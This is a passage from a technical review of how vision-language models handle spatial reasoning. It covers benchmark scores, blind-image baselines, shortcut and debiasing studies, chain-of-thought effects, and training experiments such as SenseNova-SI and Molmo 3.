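Li and colleagues also gave some models the room's 3D data as text. Among these models, the average score rose by 30.7 points for the commercial ones and 10.9 points for the general-purpose open ones. The commercial models could therefore reason about a layout once they had it, and their main difficulty was getting it from pictures. Similarly, text-only models do fairly well when a description supplies distances and angles. Giving models an image generator's picture of the room after the change helped much less, partly because the generated pictures were often wrong.

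FlowBench tested newer models and found a different result. Its questions describe a movement of one object and ask, for example, which object is then closest. On real tabletop scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and people scored 77.2%. In simulated homes, Astra scored 60.2% and people 64.2%, but 120 human answers are too few to confirm that difference. Both did well at naming the three closest objects in the tabletop scenes, but in the homes Astra scored only 23.3% on this task and people 25.0%.

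Liu and colleagues also showed models the tabletop after the movement and asked the same questions. Astra's score rose by only 3.1 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 5.0, so on this test the strongest models do almost as well when they have to infer the result of the movement as when they see it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the strongest models in late 2026

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S-Mind*, tested six general-purpose models on four older benchmarks, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at low reasoning effort. One benchmark, MindCube, tests whether a model can combine a few photographs of a scene, taken from different positions, into one layout. Astra scored 84.2% and Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 90.6%. GPT-5 had scored 56.3% in 2025, and *SpatialCLI* (2026) reported 70.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Different teams ran these tests, so the differences between scores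 are only approximate. People score about 95%, and the best models are now close to that.

The table shows how GPT-6 Astra's score varies by skill. The figures for height, depth, position and distance come from *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which has 500 questions about 20 scenes.

| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Layout from photographs by a camera that turns on the spot | 98.5 | Fu and colleagues |
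| Left or right after a described movement, simulated homes | 98.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Height | 97.6 | *Ropedia Xperience 2* |
| Relative position | 92.8 | *Ropedia Xperience 2* |
| Depth | 91.6 | *Ropedia Xperience 2* |
| Direction from another viewpoint | 57.0 | Fu and colleagues |
| Distance | 27.4 | *Ropedia Xperience 2* |

Models are therefore close to solving questions about qualitative spatial relations in ordinary scenes, and they match or exceed people where a human score exists. People scored 86.7% on questions about left and right after a movement.

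Models are much weaker at measurement. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* On spatial questions with a numerical answer, the models' average errors ranged from 16% to 31% of the true value. The models also had to work out from images how a camera had moved. Gemini 4 Argon had the smallest average error in the camera's position, 1.06 m, and a robot that misjudged its own position by that much could not pick up a cup. Astra's error was almost the same.

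The other clear weakness is taking another viewpoint. ViewSpatial, the benchmark in the table, includes questions about directions from the viewpoint of a person in the picture. All six models that Fu and colleagues tested scored between 54.8% and 57.9%. Such similar scores from six companies' models may reflect a common weakness or errors in the benchmark's answer key. Other tests support the first explanation. Frey's landscape experiment and *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) both found the same trouble with changes of viewpoint. In the latter, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% overall, while people scored 87.8%.

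### What an average score cannot show

An average score does not show which skills a model is good at. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8% overall on Ropedia Xperience 2, but 97.6% on height and 27.4% on distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 74.2% overall, answering 12 more of the 500 questions correctly. That lead is too small to rank the two models, and it comes mostly from questions on depth, distance and movement. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Astra and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash had almost the same average, but Astra scored six points higher on MindCube and seven points lower on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

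Even a high score on one skill may not come from the process the test is meant to measure. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on spatial questions, and its MindCube score rose from 46.3% to 76.8%. They then used a probe to check whether the model's activations combined several photographs into one scene. For points that appear only in the later photographs, the probe could recover 11.2% of the positions before training and 16.0% after it, so the model's answers improved much more than its representation of the combined scene.

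A score also doesn't show that the model needed the image or video. Someone who hasn't seen a video of a kitchen can still guess that its fridge is 170 cm tall. If the true height is 180 cm, VSI-Bench's scoring gives that guess 0.9 out of 1. The blind baseline, the score a model gets without the image or video, measures how well a model can score by guessing this way.

Training on similar questions can also raise a score. Fu and colleagues' own model, with 9 billion weights, matched GPT-6 Astra's average over the four benchmarks. But some of its training data came from the same sources as two of the benchmarks, MindCube and SPAR-Bench. It scored 39 and 24 points higher on those two than the model it started from, and 12 and 4 points higher on the other two.

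Lu and colleagues removed duplicates between their training and test problems, but those problems came from public websites, where any developer could have collected them. For smaller models with published training data, outsiders can at least check for overlap. *SpatialDuet* compares small models on CV-Bench, and the best of them scored 82.6%. The comparison omits MM-Spatial-3B, which scored 91.2%, because that model's developers had trained it on questions from similar templates.

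## Control experiments: removing the image, rewording the question, repeating the test

A control experiment changes one thing about a test and keeps the rest the same. If a researcher replaces a photograph of a kitchen with a plain grey rectangle, a model that relied on the photograph should score closer to chance. Other changes, such as renaming a person in the question or asking it again, should not affect the score. If a model still scores well without the picture, or scores worse because a name changed, part of its original score came from something other than the layout of the scene. Roboticists do the same when they move the objects or the camera and run a robot again.

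### The blind baseline

Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly with the images and has a blind baseline, its score without them, of 50%. The images could have added up to 50 points, and they added 20. The share of this headroom that the images account for is

(seen − blind) ÷ (100 − blind) = (70 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 40%

If the test's answer key has errors and even careful people score only 80%, the share is (70 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50), or 67%.

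In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.7% with the pictures and 38.6% with grey rectangles in their place, so the pictures closed 39% of the gap between the score without them and a perfect score. Random guessing would score 38.8%, so the questions alone didn't help this model.

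Blind scores can be far higher on other subjects. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks, and four leading models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This figure is the score without images divided by the score with them, so a model that scored 50% without and 70% with would have kept 71%. It includes correct guesses. The most extreme result came from a small text-only model that the team trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same benchmark.

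A blind baseline also depends on the instructions. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked as if the image were there. A model that declines to answer gets no credit for that question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15% on one benchmark with grey pictures, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably declined often.

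A real but wrong picture is a stricter control than a blank one, because a model may notice that a picture is blank and reject it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired questions with blank pictures, other pictures of the same kind and pictures from a different subject. Ten open models answered between 45% and 88% of these questions as though they had the right picture. The questions covered subjects such as medical scans and documents, so the rates may differ for spatial questions.

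### How a model can know the size of a bed

A model can guess the length of a bed in a video it has not seen, because most adult beds are about two metres long and a model can learn this from text. The distance from the bed to the door varies much more between homes, so asking for that distance is a better test of whether the model used the video.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call this a knowledge-based shortcut. They also found statistical shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is closer in none of 42. Software that generates training questions from the same templates can reproduce these patterns,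 so a model can learn them without seeing the test.

Training does little to discourage such shortcuts, as Ahmed and colleagues show with a short argument. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. A model that makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image pays an average extra penalty of

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured here in bits. Suppose the training questions follow the same pattern as the books in CV-Bench, and the image always settles the answer. The second term is then zero, and the first is the uncertainty of an event that happens 60 times in 64, which is 0.34 bits. If each object were closer half the time, it would be 1 bit. The books questions therefore give a model about a third as much reason to look at the picture.

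To measure how much these patterns alone can raise a benchmark score, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four-fifths of the benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had scored every question. Training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. Learning these patterns could therefore make a model look much better at spatial reasoning than it is.

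### A debiased VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then built VSI-Bench-Debiased by using hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, including many about objects close to the average size for their kind. They tested a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on both versions of the benchmark, before and after training it on 10,000 VSI-Bench-style questions they had generated about other rooms.

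| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original test, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased test, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased test, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original test, training raised the score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. A model could therefore make most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning without seeing the rooms. On the debiased test, the gain was 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it.

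Removing the same number of questions at random left the trained model's gap at 12.4 on average, so the wider gap on the debiased test came from which questions the filters removed. But the filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. The debiased test also had fewer beds of ordinary length, so a person with sensible expectations about furniture sizes would probably do worse on it too.

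### When a shortcut counts against a model

People also need to assume something about the usual size of things to judge a distance from one ordinary photograph, so a model that does the same is reasoning sensibly. Relying on that assumption becomes a fault when the picture contradicts it, for example if a model says that a child's bed is two metres long although a chair beside it shows that it is much shorter. Tests with unusual objects can therefore separate sensible use of prior knowledge from failure to use the picture, which a high score without the image on ordinary objects cannot do.

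A shortcut in a test also does not prove that a model relies on it. Before its extra training, LLaVA-Video-7B gained almost the same amount from the video on the original and debiased tests. The video therefore helped it about as much on the deleted questions as on the remaining ones, even though the deleted questions were easier to guess. The two gains diverged only after the model trained on similar questions. A blind score of 50% shows that a model can answer half the questions without the picture, but the model may still use the picture when it has one.

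A model that scores poorly without the image may still use shortcuts when it has the image, because some shortcuts depend on visual cues. Min and colleagues found that models often treat the higher of two objects in a photograph as the farther one. Replacing the photograph with a grey rectangle removes that cue along with everything else, so a blind test cannot detect this shortcut.

### Grey pictures and written-out reasoning

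Kancheti and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning, known as chain of thought, helps with spatial questions. They tested eight versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained further to reason in this way, and seven scored lower than the original model answering directly.

In a control called No-Image++, the researchers kept the grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which became the only correct answer. The table shows average scores over the 13 benchmarks for the original model and three of the eight reasoning versions. The last column uses the headroom formula above.

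| Model | Real picture | Grey picture | No-Image++ | Share of headroom from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 62.7 | 38.6 | 76.4 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | 59.7 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 36% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 41.3 | 47.7 | 34% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 25.3 | 34% |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 44.2 | 5.6 | 33% |

Vision-G1 had the highest score with real pictures, but it also had the highest blind score, so its small lead over the original model may come from better guessing. GThinker almost never reported that it could see nothing. Given a blank picture and asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, another reasoning model, ViGoRL, wrote that the cave entrance was below them and gave coordinates.

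No-Image++ measures whether a model detects that evidence is missing, not whether it uses the evidence it has. GThinker failed No-Image++ almost completely and still gained 18 points from real pictures. Instructions also account for some of the failures. ViGoRL's standard prompt instructed it to pick the most relevant option when the answer was unclear, and the prompt for one of the benchmarks forbade "insufficient information" as a reply.

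Reasoning before answering lowered scores by about three points on average across several families of models, but the effect depended on the task. Eight of nine general-purpose models did worse on the perception test BLINK, but six of the nine did better on 3DSRBench, which tests 3D relations between objects. Writing out steps can help a model combine facts it has read correctly from the picture, but it cannot correct a misread fact, and a long text gives the model more chances to invent details.

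Written-out reasoning had little effect on OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with it and 69.7% without it, while GPT-4o gained half a point. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that short explanations do less harm. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per answer, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600. The title's claim that chain of thought degrades spatial reasoning therefore applies mainly to the open models, large as well as small. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 72 billion weights each lost 2.6 points.

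### The same room as text, pictures or 3D points

A point cloud is a set of points in 3D space, usually measured by a depth camera, that trace the surfaces in a room. It records distances that a single photograph does not, so models that take point clouds as input should have an advantage on spatial questions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Point, the Vision and the Text* by presenting the same scanned rooms in three forms. Text-only models received a list of objects with their positions and sizes, vision models received video frames, and 3D models received the point cloud, in some cases with pictures.

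The team also controlled for a bias in an older benchmark, ScanQA, in which certain objects nearly always appear in certain relations. Their version, ScanReQA, turns each relation into four questions. If a lamp is to the left of a sofa, the model must say what is to the left of the sofa, where the lamp is relative to the sofa, what is to the right of the lamp, and where the sofa is relative to the lamp. A model that knows the layout should get all four right.

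Text-only models answered all four questions about a relation correctly for 3.5% of the relations on average, vision models for 5.5% and 3D models for 6.3%. Two video models with extra training on indoor scenes averaged 11.3%. Point clouds gave little advantage over pictures, although the 3D models were older and smaller than vision models such as GPT-5.4, which scored 7.3%. All the 3D models did much worse on the reversed questions than on the original ones.

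These percentages look worse than they are, because the scoring requires close matches to the expected wording and four correct answers in a row. LEO, the best 3D model, answered 28.5% of the individual questions correctly. If its four answers were unrelated, it would get all of them right in 0.285⁴, or 0.7%, of cases. It got all four right in 11.2% of cases, so its answers about a pair of objects tend to agree, though some pairs may just be easier than others.

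The team also tested LEO without the point cloud data for the two relevant objects, and its score on individual questions fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model needs these data. But LEO kept more than nine-tenths of its score, which suggests that most of its correct answers came from the question, the other objects or patterns learned in training.

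### Linked questions

A model might answer one question about a home correctly from a single frame of video and then contradict itself on the next. *ChainSpace* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,304 chains of three multiple-choice questions about 326 videos of real homes. In one type of chain, the questions ask for the total number of one kind of object in the home, then its distribution among the rooms, and then a finer count in one room.

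The chain score gives 0.5 points for each correct answer, 1.25 to 2 extra points for each correct pair, and 3 more if all three answers are correct. Dividing by the maximum of 9.25 gives a score between 0 and 1. A model that gets only the first two questions right scores 3 ÷ 9.25, or 0.32. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the questions correctly and had an average chain score of 0.33.

Most of that difference comes from the scoring rule. If GPT-5's correct answers had been scattered at random, its chain score would have been about 0.23, so it was more consistent than expected from its accuracy alone. Comparing models is more informative. RoboBrain2.5, an open model with extensive spatial training, answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen3-VL-8B (33.8% against 33.4%), but its chain score was lower (0.134 against 0.152).

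The researchers also gave models the correct answers to the earlier questions before asking the third. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the third question from 35% to 41%, so its earlier mistakes had caused some of the later ones. Even with the correct earlier answers, it got most of the third questions wrong.

Linked questions may also be better training material. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 50,000 chains from simulated homes, and its chain score rose from 0.152 to 0.169. A control trained on the same videos, questions and answers, but with each question presented separately, scored 0.148, so the small gain came from linking the questions. On VSI-Bench, the linked version scored 58.8 and the control 58.1, compared with 57.9 for the model before this training.

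### Repeating and rewording the question

A benchmark that asks each question once, in one form, can also make a model look better than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or the arrangement of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

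The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates add up over a family's 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across attempts, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, on whole families. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time, so asking again would rarely fix a mistake.

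Rewording often exposed errors that repetition would have missed. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. Pictures can be varied too. In the ChainSpace experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.6% on 3DSRBench and 49.8% on the version with mirrored pictures, although mirroring changes little about a scene except left and right.

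| Whole families correct, % | Maths and algorithms | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18, sorted the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon, also one of the 18, repeated the sorting and attributed 72% to perception. More reasoning helped little with such mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose by 42 points on maths and algorithms but by only 3 on vision. Like the BLINK results, this suggests that the main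 limit is what models extract from the picture.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly in a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the reworded versions. In a larger pool of candidate questions, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, so people also sometimes answer from expectation. People were most accurate on the vision questions in that pool and least accurate on the maths, the reverse of the models.

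## Training experiments: what changes when spatial data are added

In a training experiment, researchers train a model further on extra data and give it the same tests before and after, whereas control experiments change the test and keep the model fixed. Any real change in the score comes from the extra training, so these experiments are the most direct evidence that spatial ability comes from data. They do not show what the model learned, which could be a better way of working out layouts or just familiarity with one kind of question.

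### From a photograph to a training question

Most teams make their training questions by the procedure Mallahnezhad and colleagues describe, in which software computes a spatial fact and puts it into a sentence template. For an ordinary photograph, specialised AI models first outline the objects and estimate each pixel's depth and the camera's properties. Software then combines these results into a list of objects with 3D positions.

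Suppose the focal length is 1000 and the centre of the picture is at pixel column 960. A mug appears at column 760 with an estimated depth of 2 m. A lamp appears at the same height in the picture, at column 1260, with a depth of 2.5 m. Each object's sideways position is

sideways position = (column − centre column) × depth ÷ focal length

which gives −0.4 m for the mug and 0.75 m for the lamp. The mug is therefore 1.15 m to the left of the lamp and 0.5 m nearer the camera, and the distance between them is √(1.15² + 0.5²), or 1.25 m. The software inserts the names into templates such as "How far is [A] from [B]?" and "Is [A] to the left of [B]?", with the answers "1.25 m" and "yes". It has the answer before it writes the question, so one rule can label millions of pictures.

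Errors in the depth estimates end up in the training answers. If the depth model overestimates every distance by 20%, a true distance of 1.25 m is labeled 1.50 m, and the language model learns to give that number. Scans made with a depth camera avoid much of this error, but they cover fewer kinds of places.

SpatialVLM (2024) was the first project to generate spatial training questions from images on a very large scale. Its developers suspected that models handled space badly because their training data contained little spatial information, not because of their design. Their pipeline generated questions from ordinary internet images, mostly about how two objects relate to each other. During testing, the trained model received only the photograph and the question, so it had to judge depth from what it had learned.

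Some later teams changed the final step by using a language model to reword the templates or write questions from captions, which adds variety but risks invented details. Fixed wording may matter less than one would expect. SpatialRGPT, another 2024 model, scored 91.8 on its developers' qualitative test questions and still scored 90.0 after GPT-4 rephrased them.

Other teams give the model depth as an input. SpatialBot, which was trained with depth maps, scored over 99% on a depth task, against roughly 84% to 90% for models that received only the photograph. When GPT-4o, which had no such training, was given a depth map, its accuracy on the positions of objects fell from 70.6% to 61.8%. So a model has to learn to use geometric information before it benefits from it.

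### SenseNova-SI and its eight million examples

The fullest published experiment is SenseNova-SI, which SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Cai and colleagues trained existing models on 8.5 million question-answer pairs without changing the models' designs. About 0.6 million pairs were general questions about images, and another 3.3 million came from ten public spatial datasets. Those datasets dealt mostly with measurement and simple relations, so the team generated 4.5 million more pairs from 3D datasets such as ScanNet and Matterport3D, with an emphasis on changes of viewpoint. The new questions include how the camera moved between two pictures and where the fridge would be for someone standing at the stove.

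The team sorted the data by five abilities: measurement, spatial relations, reconstructing an object from a few views, taking another perspective, and reasoning that combines several of these. These categories come from the team's earlier *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), which merged those used by existing benchmarks. The data therefore cover, almost by design, the skills that benchmarks test.

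The table shows scores for two of the four models the team trained.

| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B before | after | Qwen3-VL-8B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7 | 54.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 38.1 |
| 3DSRBench | 44.3 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| BLINK | 53.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
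| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 72.5 |

Both models gained most on MindCube, and their training data included 10,000 questions from MindCube's training set, which does not overlap with the test. InternVL3-8B's second-largest gain was on VSI-Bench, and the training data also contained the same kinds of questions as that test, such as planning a route through a filmed room. On EmbSpatial, which tests relations between objects as seen by a robot or person in the scene, three of the four trained models got worse. Qwen3-VL-8B also did worse on two other tests, and its average gain was about half of InternVL3-8B's, perhaps because its pretraining had already included purpose-built spatial questions.

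Model size mattered for some skills. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL3, trained on the same data, scored 63.7 on VSI-Bench, not far behind the larger version, but only 41.8 on MindCube. Cai and colleagues suggest that the small model lacks the capacity to learn changes of viewpoint reliably, although it improved by 20 points on ViewSpatial, which also tests this skill.

### Did SenseNova-SI learn anything it had not practised?

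MMSI-Bench is the most useful of these benchmarks for judging transfer, because researchers wrote each question by hand. InternVL3-8B scored three points above guessing before the training and 18 points above it afterwards, an improvement that is unlikely to come from memorised templates. But people score 97.2%, so the trained model still fails most of the questions that people find easy.

Cai and colleagues also trained models on a single dataset to see which other skills would improve. In one experiment, a model that learned to match a first-person view of an activity to an outside view of it got better at counting right turns along a path through a maze and at working out how a camera had rotated. In another, a model that learned to recognise objects shared by two pictures of a messy table improved on handmade questions about camera movement and the appearance of objects. The test questions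 look very different from the training questions, so the skill they share is probably relating two views. The team calls the results early signs of generalisation, but they cover only a few tasks.

The models also handled videos longer than any in their training, which used at most 16 frames per example. After training, InternVL3-8B scored 64.6 on VSI-Bench with 16 frames, 68.7 with 32, and 66.3 with 128. However, a version of SenseNova-SI scored about as well as guessing on SpaceCast-Bench, where most questions require a model to imagine a change to the room. The extra training taught the models to relate views of a scene as it is, but that skill did not extend to altered scenes.

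### SenseNova-SI's tests for shortcuts

On the debiased version of VSI-Bench, SenseNova-SI (the trained InternVL3-8B) scored between 5.7 and 6.6 points lower than on the original, depending on the number of frames. Cambrian-S-7B, another model with spatial training, lost between 7.3 and 8.9 points. SenseNova-SI therefore seems to depend somewhat less on patterns in the questions, but the difference is small.

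The team then tested the trained model on MindCube without the pictures, and its score fell from 85.6 to 52.5. The pictures had therefore closed 70% of the gap between the lower score and a perfect one. An older model trained only on MindCube's questions scored 51.7 with pictures and 50.7 without, so it had learned almost nothing about using them.

SenseNova-SI's blind baseline, which leaves out the pictures, also shows how much the questions alone can contribute. On MindCube, where guessing scores 33, InternVL3-8B scored 41.5 with the pictures before training and 52.5 without them after training. The training therefore taught it patterns in the wording or the answers that raise its score considerably on this test. It also taught the model a way to use the pictures, which raises the score more.

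A third check rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation. SenseNova-SI's score fell to 75.6, and the older MindCube model's fell to 23.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers have described no special training for this test, fell from 70.9 to 59.6, a drop about as large as SenseNova-SI's.

Cai and colleagues found that each further batch of data helped less than the one before, and they doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level. Adding written-out reasoning did not help. Three versions trained on about 100,000 examples each, with different styles of reasoning about relative direction, scored between 17.0 and 31.8 on VSI-Bench, while a version trained on plain answers scored 40.6. They found that the long explanations tended to contradict themselves.

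### Molmo 3

*Molmo 3* (December 2026) announced two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, trained for 3D perception by Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. The first training stage used single images to teach basic skills. The second added videos and sets of several images. It used 22.32 million different examples, including the training data of the previous model, Molmo 2, to preserve its general abilities.

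Existing images with 3D labels come mostly from a few settings, such as indoor rooms and driving, so Ai2 built 11 new datasets by using human labellers, generating data by computer and selecting from existing data. The new datasets include labels for depth, the direction a surface faces, and the location of the same point in different views.

Molmo 3 8B beat GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at estimating the depth of a point and the direction a surface faces. It also led the other vision-language models at finding the same point from several viewpoints. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), using Ai2's figures, that the model scored higher than Astra on 11 of 13 abilities and higher than Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-27B on all 13.

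The result suggests that a small model can outperform Astra at judging distance, where Astra is weak, if it gets enough of the right training. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, because the models also differ in size, design and the rest of their training. Molmo 3's design also contributed to its performance, which fell when Ai2 made it write coordinates as text instead of marking a location by selecting a part of the image with a special token. Ai2 also built the tests of pointing across viewpoints itself.

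Two results bear more directly on spatial understanding. Molmo 3 had the highest average score among the general-purpose open models in its comparison on spatial and robotics questions, which test more than pointing or depth. Ai2 also built a robot controller from the 4B model. The controller matched Qwen models of similar size on standard manipulation tasks and did better on more spatially demanding ones. Controlling a robot is a different task, not just a different kind of question, but it required further training on robot data.

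Ai2 also trained the models to estimate the probability that an object in the request appears in the image. Users can set a threshold below which the model reports no match. This addresses the fault seen in other models, which described objects that were not there when tested with blank pictures.

### Keeping the data and changing the design

A model's design, as well as its training data, might limit its spatial scores. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* with LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. They changed two other parts of the model while keeping the language model, training data and training procedure the same.

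The first was the image encoder, where the team replaced the original, CLIP, with SigLIP, SigLIP2 or AIMv2. CLIP learned by matching whole pictures to captions, which does not require it to record exactly where things are. AIMv2 learned partly by predicting images piece by piece, which gives it more incentive to encode position.

The second was how the model numbers the pieces, or patches, of a picture. Most designs number them in one long line, row after row. In a grid of 16 × 16 patches, a patch and the one directly below it are 16 places apart, while the last patch in one row is next to the first patch in the next row. The alternative, 2D position encoding, gives each patch a row number and a column number.

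The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the seven tests.

| Model | CV-Bench 2D | Seen from above (TopViewRS) | True or false relations (VSR) | Counting (CountBenchQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 49.0 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| CLIP, 2D positions | 44.3 | 28.3 | 57.2 | 29.0 |
| AIMv2 | 46.6 | 33.9 | 56.2 | 73.9 |
| AIMv2, 2D positions | 43.2 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 71.9 |
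| Qwen2.5-VL, for comparison | 75.4 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder dominates spatial performance and that AIMv2 gives the most consistent improvement. Their scores only partly support this. AIMv2 made a large difference to counting, but the original CLIP version scored highest among the LLaVA variants on CV-Bench 2D, TopViewRS and MMVP. Two-dimensional positions helped in 11 of 28 comparisons. With every encoder, they improved the true-or-false test but worsened both counting tests and TopViewRS.

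The gap to Qwen2.5-VL is far wider than most of the gaps among the LLaVA variants. Qwen2.5-VL had different training data and a different design, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. Neither change to LLaVA closed the gap when the model was trained on its original data, which the developers did not collect to teach spatial skills. The study used small images (256 × 256 pixels), and Alam and colleagues plan to test separately whether that limited the scores.

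### Training on images compared with training on video

Video might teach a model about space without any 3D labels, because a moving camera shows the same room from many positions. Li's *Probing VideoLLMs for 3D Awareness* compares two models with the same design: LLaVA-OneVision-SI, which was trained only on images, and LLaVA-Video, which started from that model and was trained further on video. It tests both on Beacon3D, whose questions about scanned rooms each have one verified answer. The models answer in their own words, and GPT-5 grades the answers.

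The image model answered 57.7% of the questions correctly and the video model 62.0%. The image model got all three questions right for 19.7% of objects, and the video model did so for 22.9%. The improvement did not come from better vision. Li's probes estimated depth equally well from the output of both models' vision encoders, and the encoders were about equally good at matching points between views.

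Li found the difference inside the language model, which takes in the frames of a video as one sequence and links them to the question through attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on information from other tokens. The early layers of the image model relied heavily on the last frame, while the video model's attention was spread more evenly over the frames. Li also blocked the flow of information from the video to the question after a chosen layer. The video model could still answer well when the block began after about the sixth layer, while the image model needed more layers. The video model seems to have learned to combine views.

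However, the video training data contained about 94,000 questions about spatial relations. The model may have improved because of the moving camera or because of those questions. Separating these explanations would require training a third model, either on the same videos without the spatial questions or on a similar number of spatial questions about still images.

Training on video made the model more accurate, but also more dependent on the order of the frames. Playing a film of a room backwards does not change the room's layout, so it should not change the answers to questions about that layout. Li asked each question with the frames forward and in reverse. Among the questions a model got right at least once, the image model was right in only one order on 13.0%, and the video model on 15.8%.

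Li also trained the video model on 36,000 captions that describe an object and its surroundings in a film of a room. Its score on Beacon3D rose from 62.0% to 63.2%, and from 22.9% to 26.0% on the stricter measure. These gains are small, but shared question templates cannot explain them, because the model was trained on captions and tested on questions. The captions came from ScanNet rooms, yet the model gained more on MultiScan, a different collection (3.2 points), than on ScanNet (0.8 points). Shuffling the frames during this training reduced the model's dependence on frame order to 14.3%.

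### When extra data lower a score

Five other teams had built 3D models from the same LLaVA-Video by adding 3D information and training on questions and captions from scanned rooms. Four of the five models scored 4.2 to 8.5 points lower than LLaVA-Video on Beacon3D. Three of those four had trained on about 223,000 ScanNet examples, and two of the three scored lower even on ScanNet rooms. Li concludes that the models had overfitted to older benchmarks, which contain flawed questions, and had not acquired a general understanding of 3D space. Beacon3D's open-ended format may also account for part of the loss, because models trained on short, uniform answers can adapt badly to other questions. The fifth model, ROSS3D, was also trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the video, and it scored about the same as LLaVA-Video.

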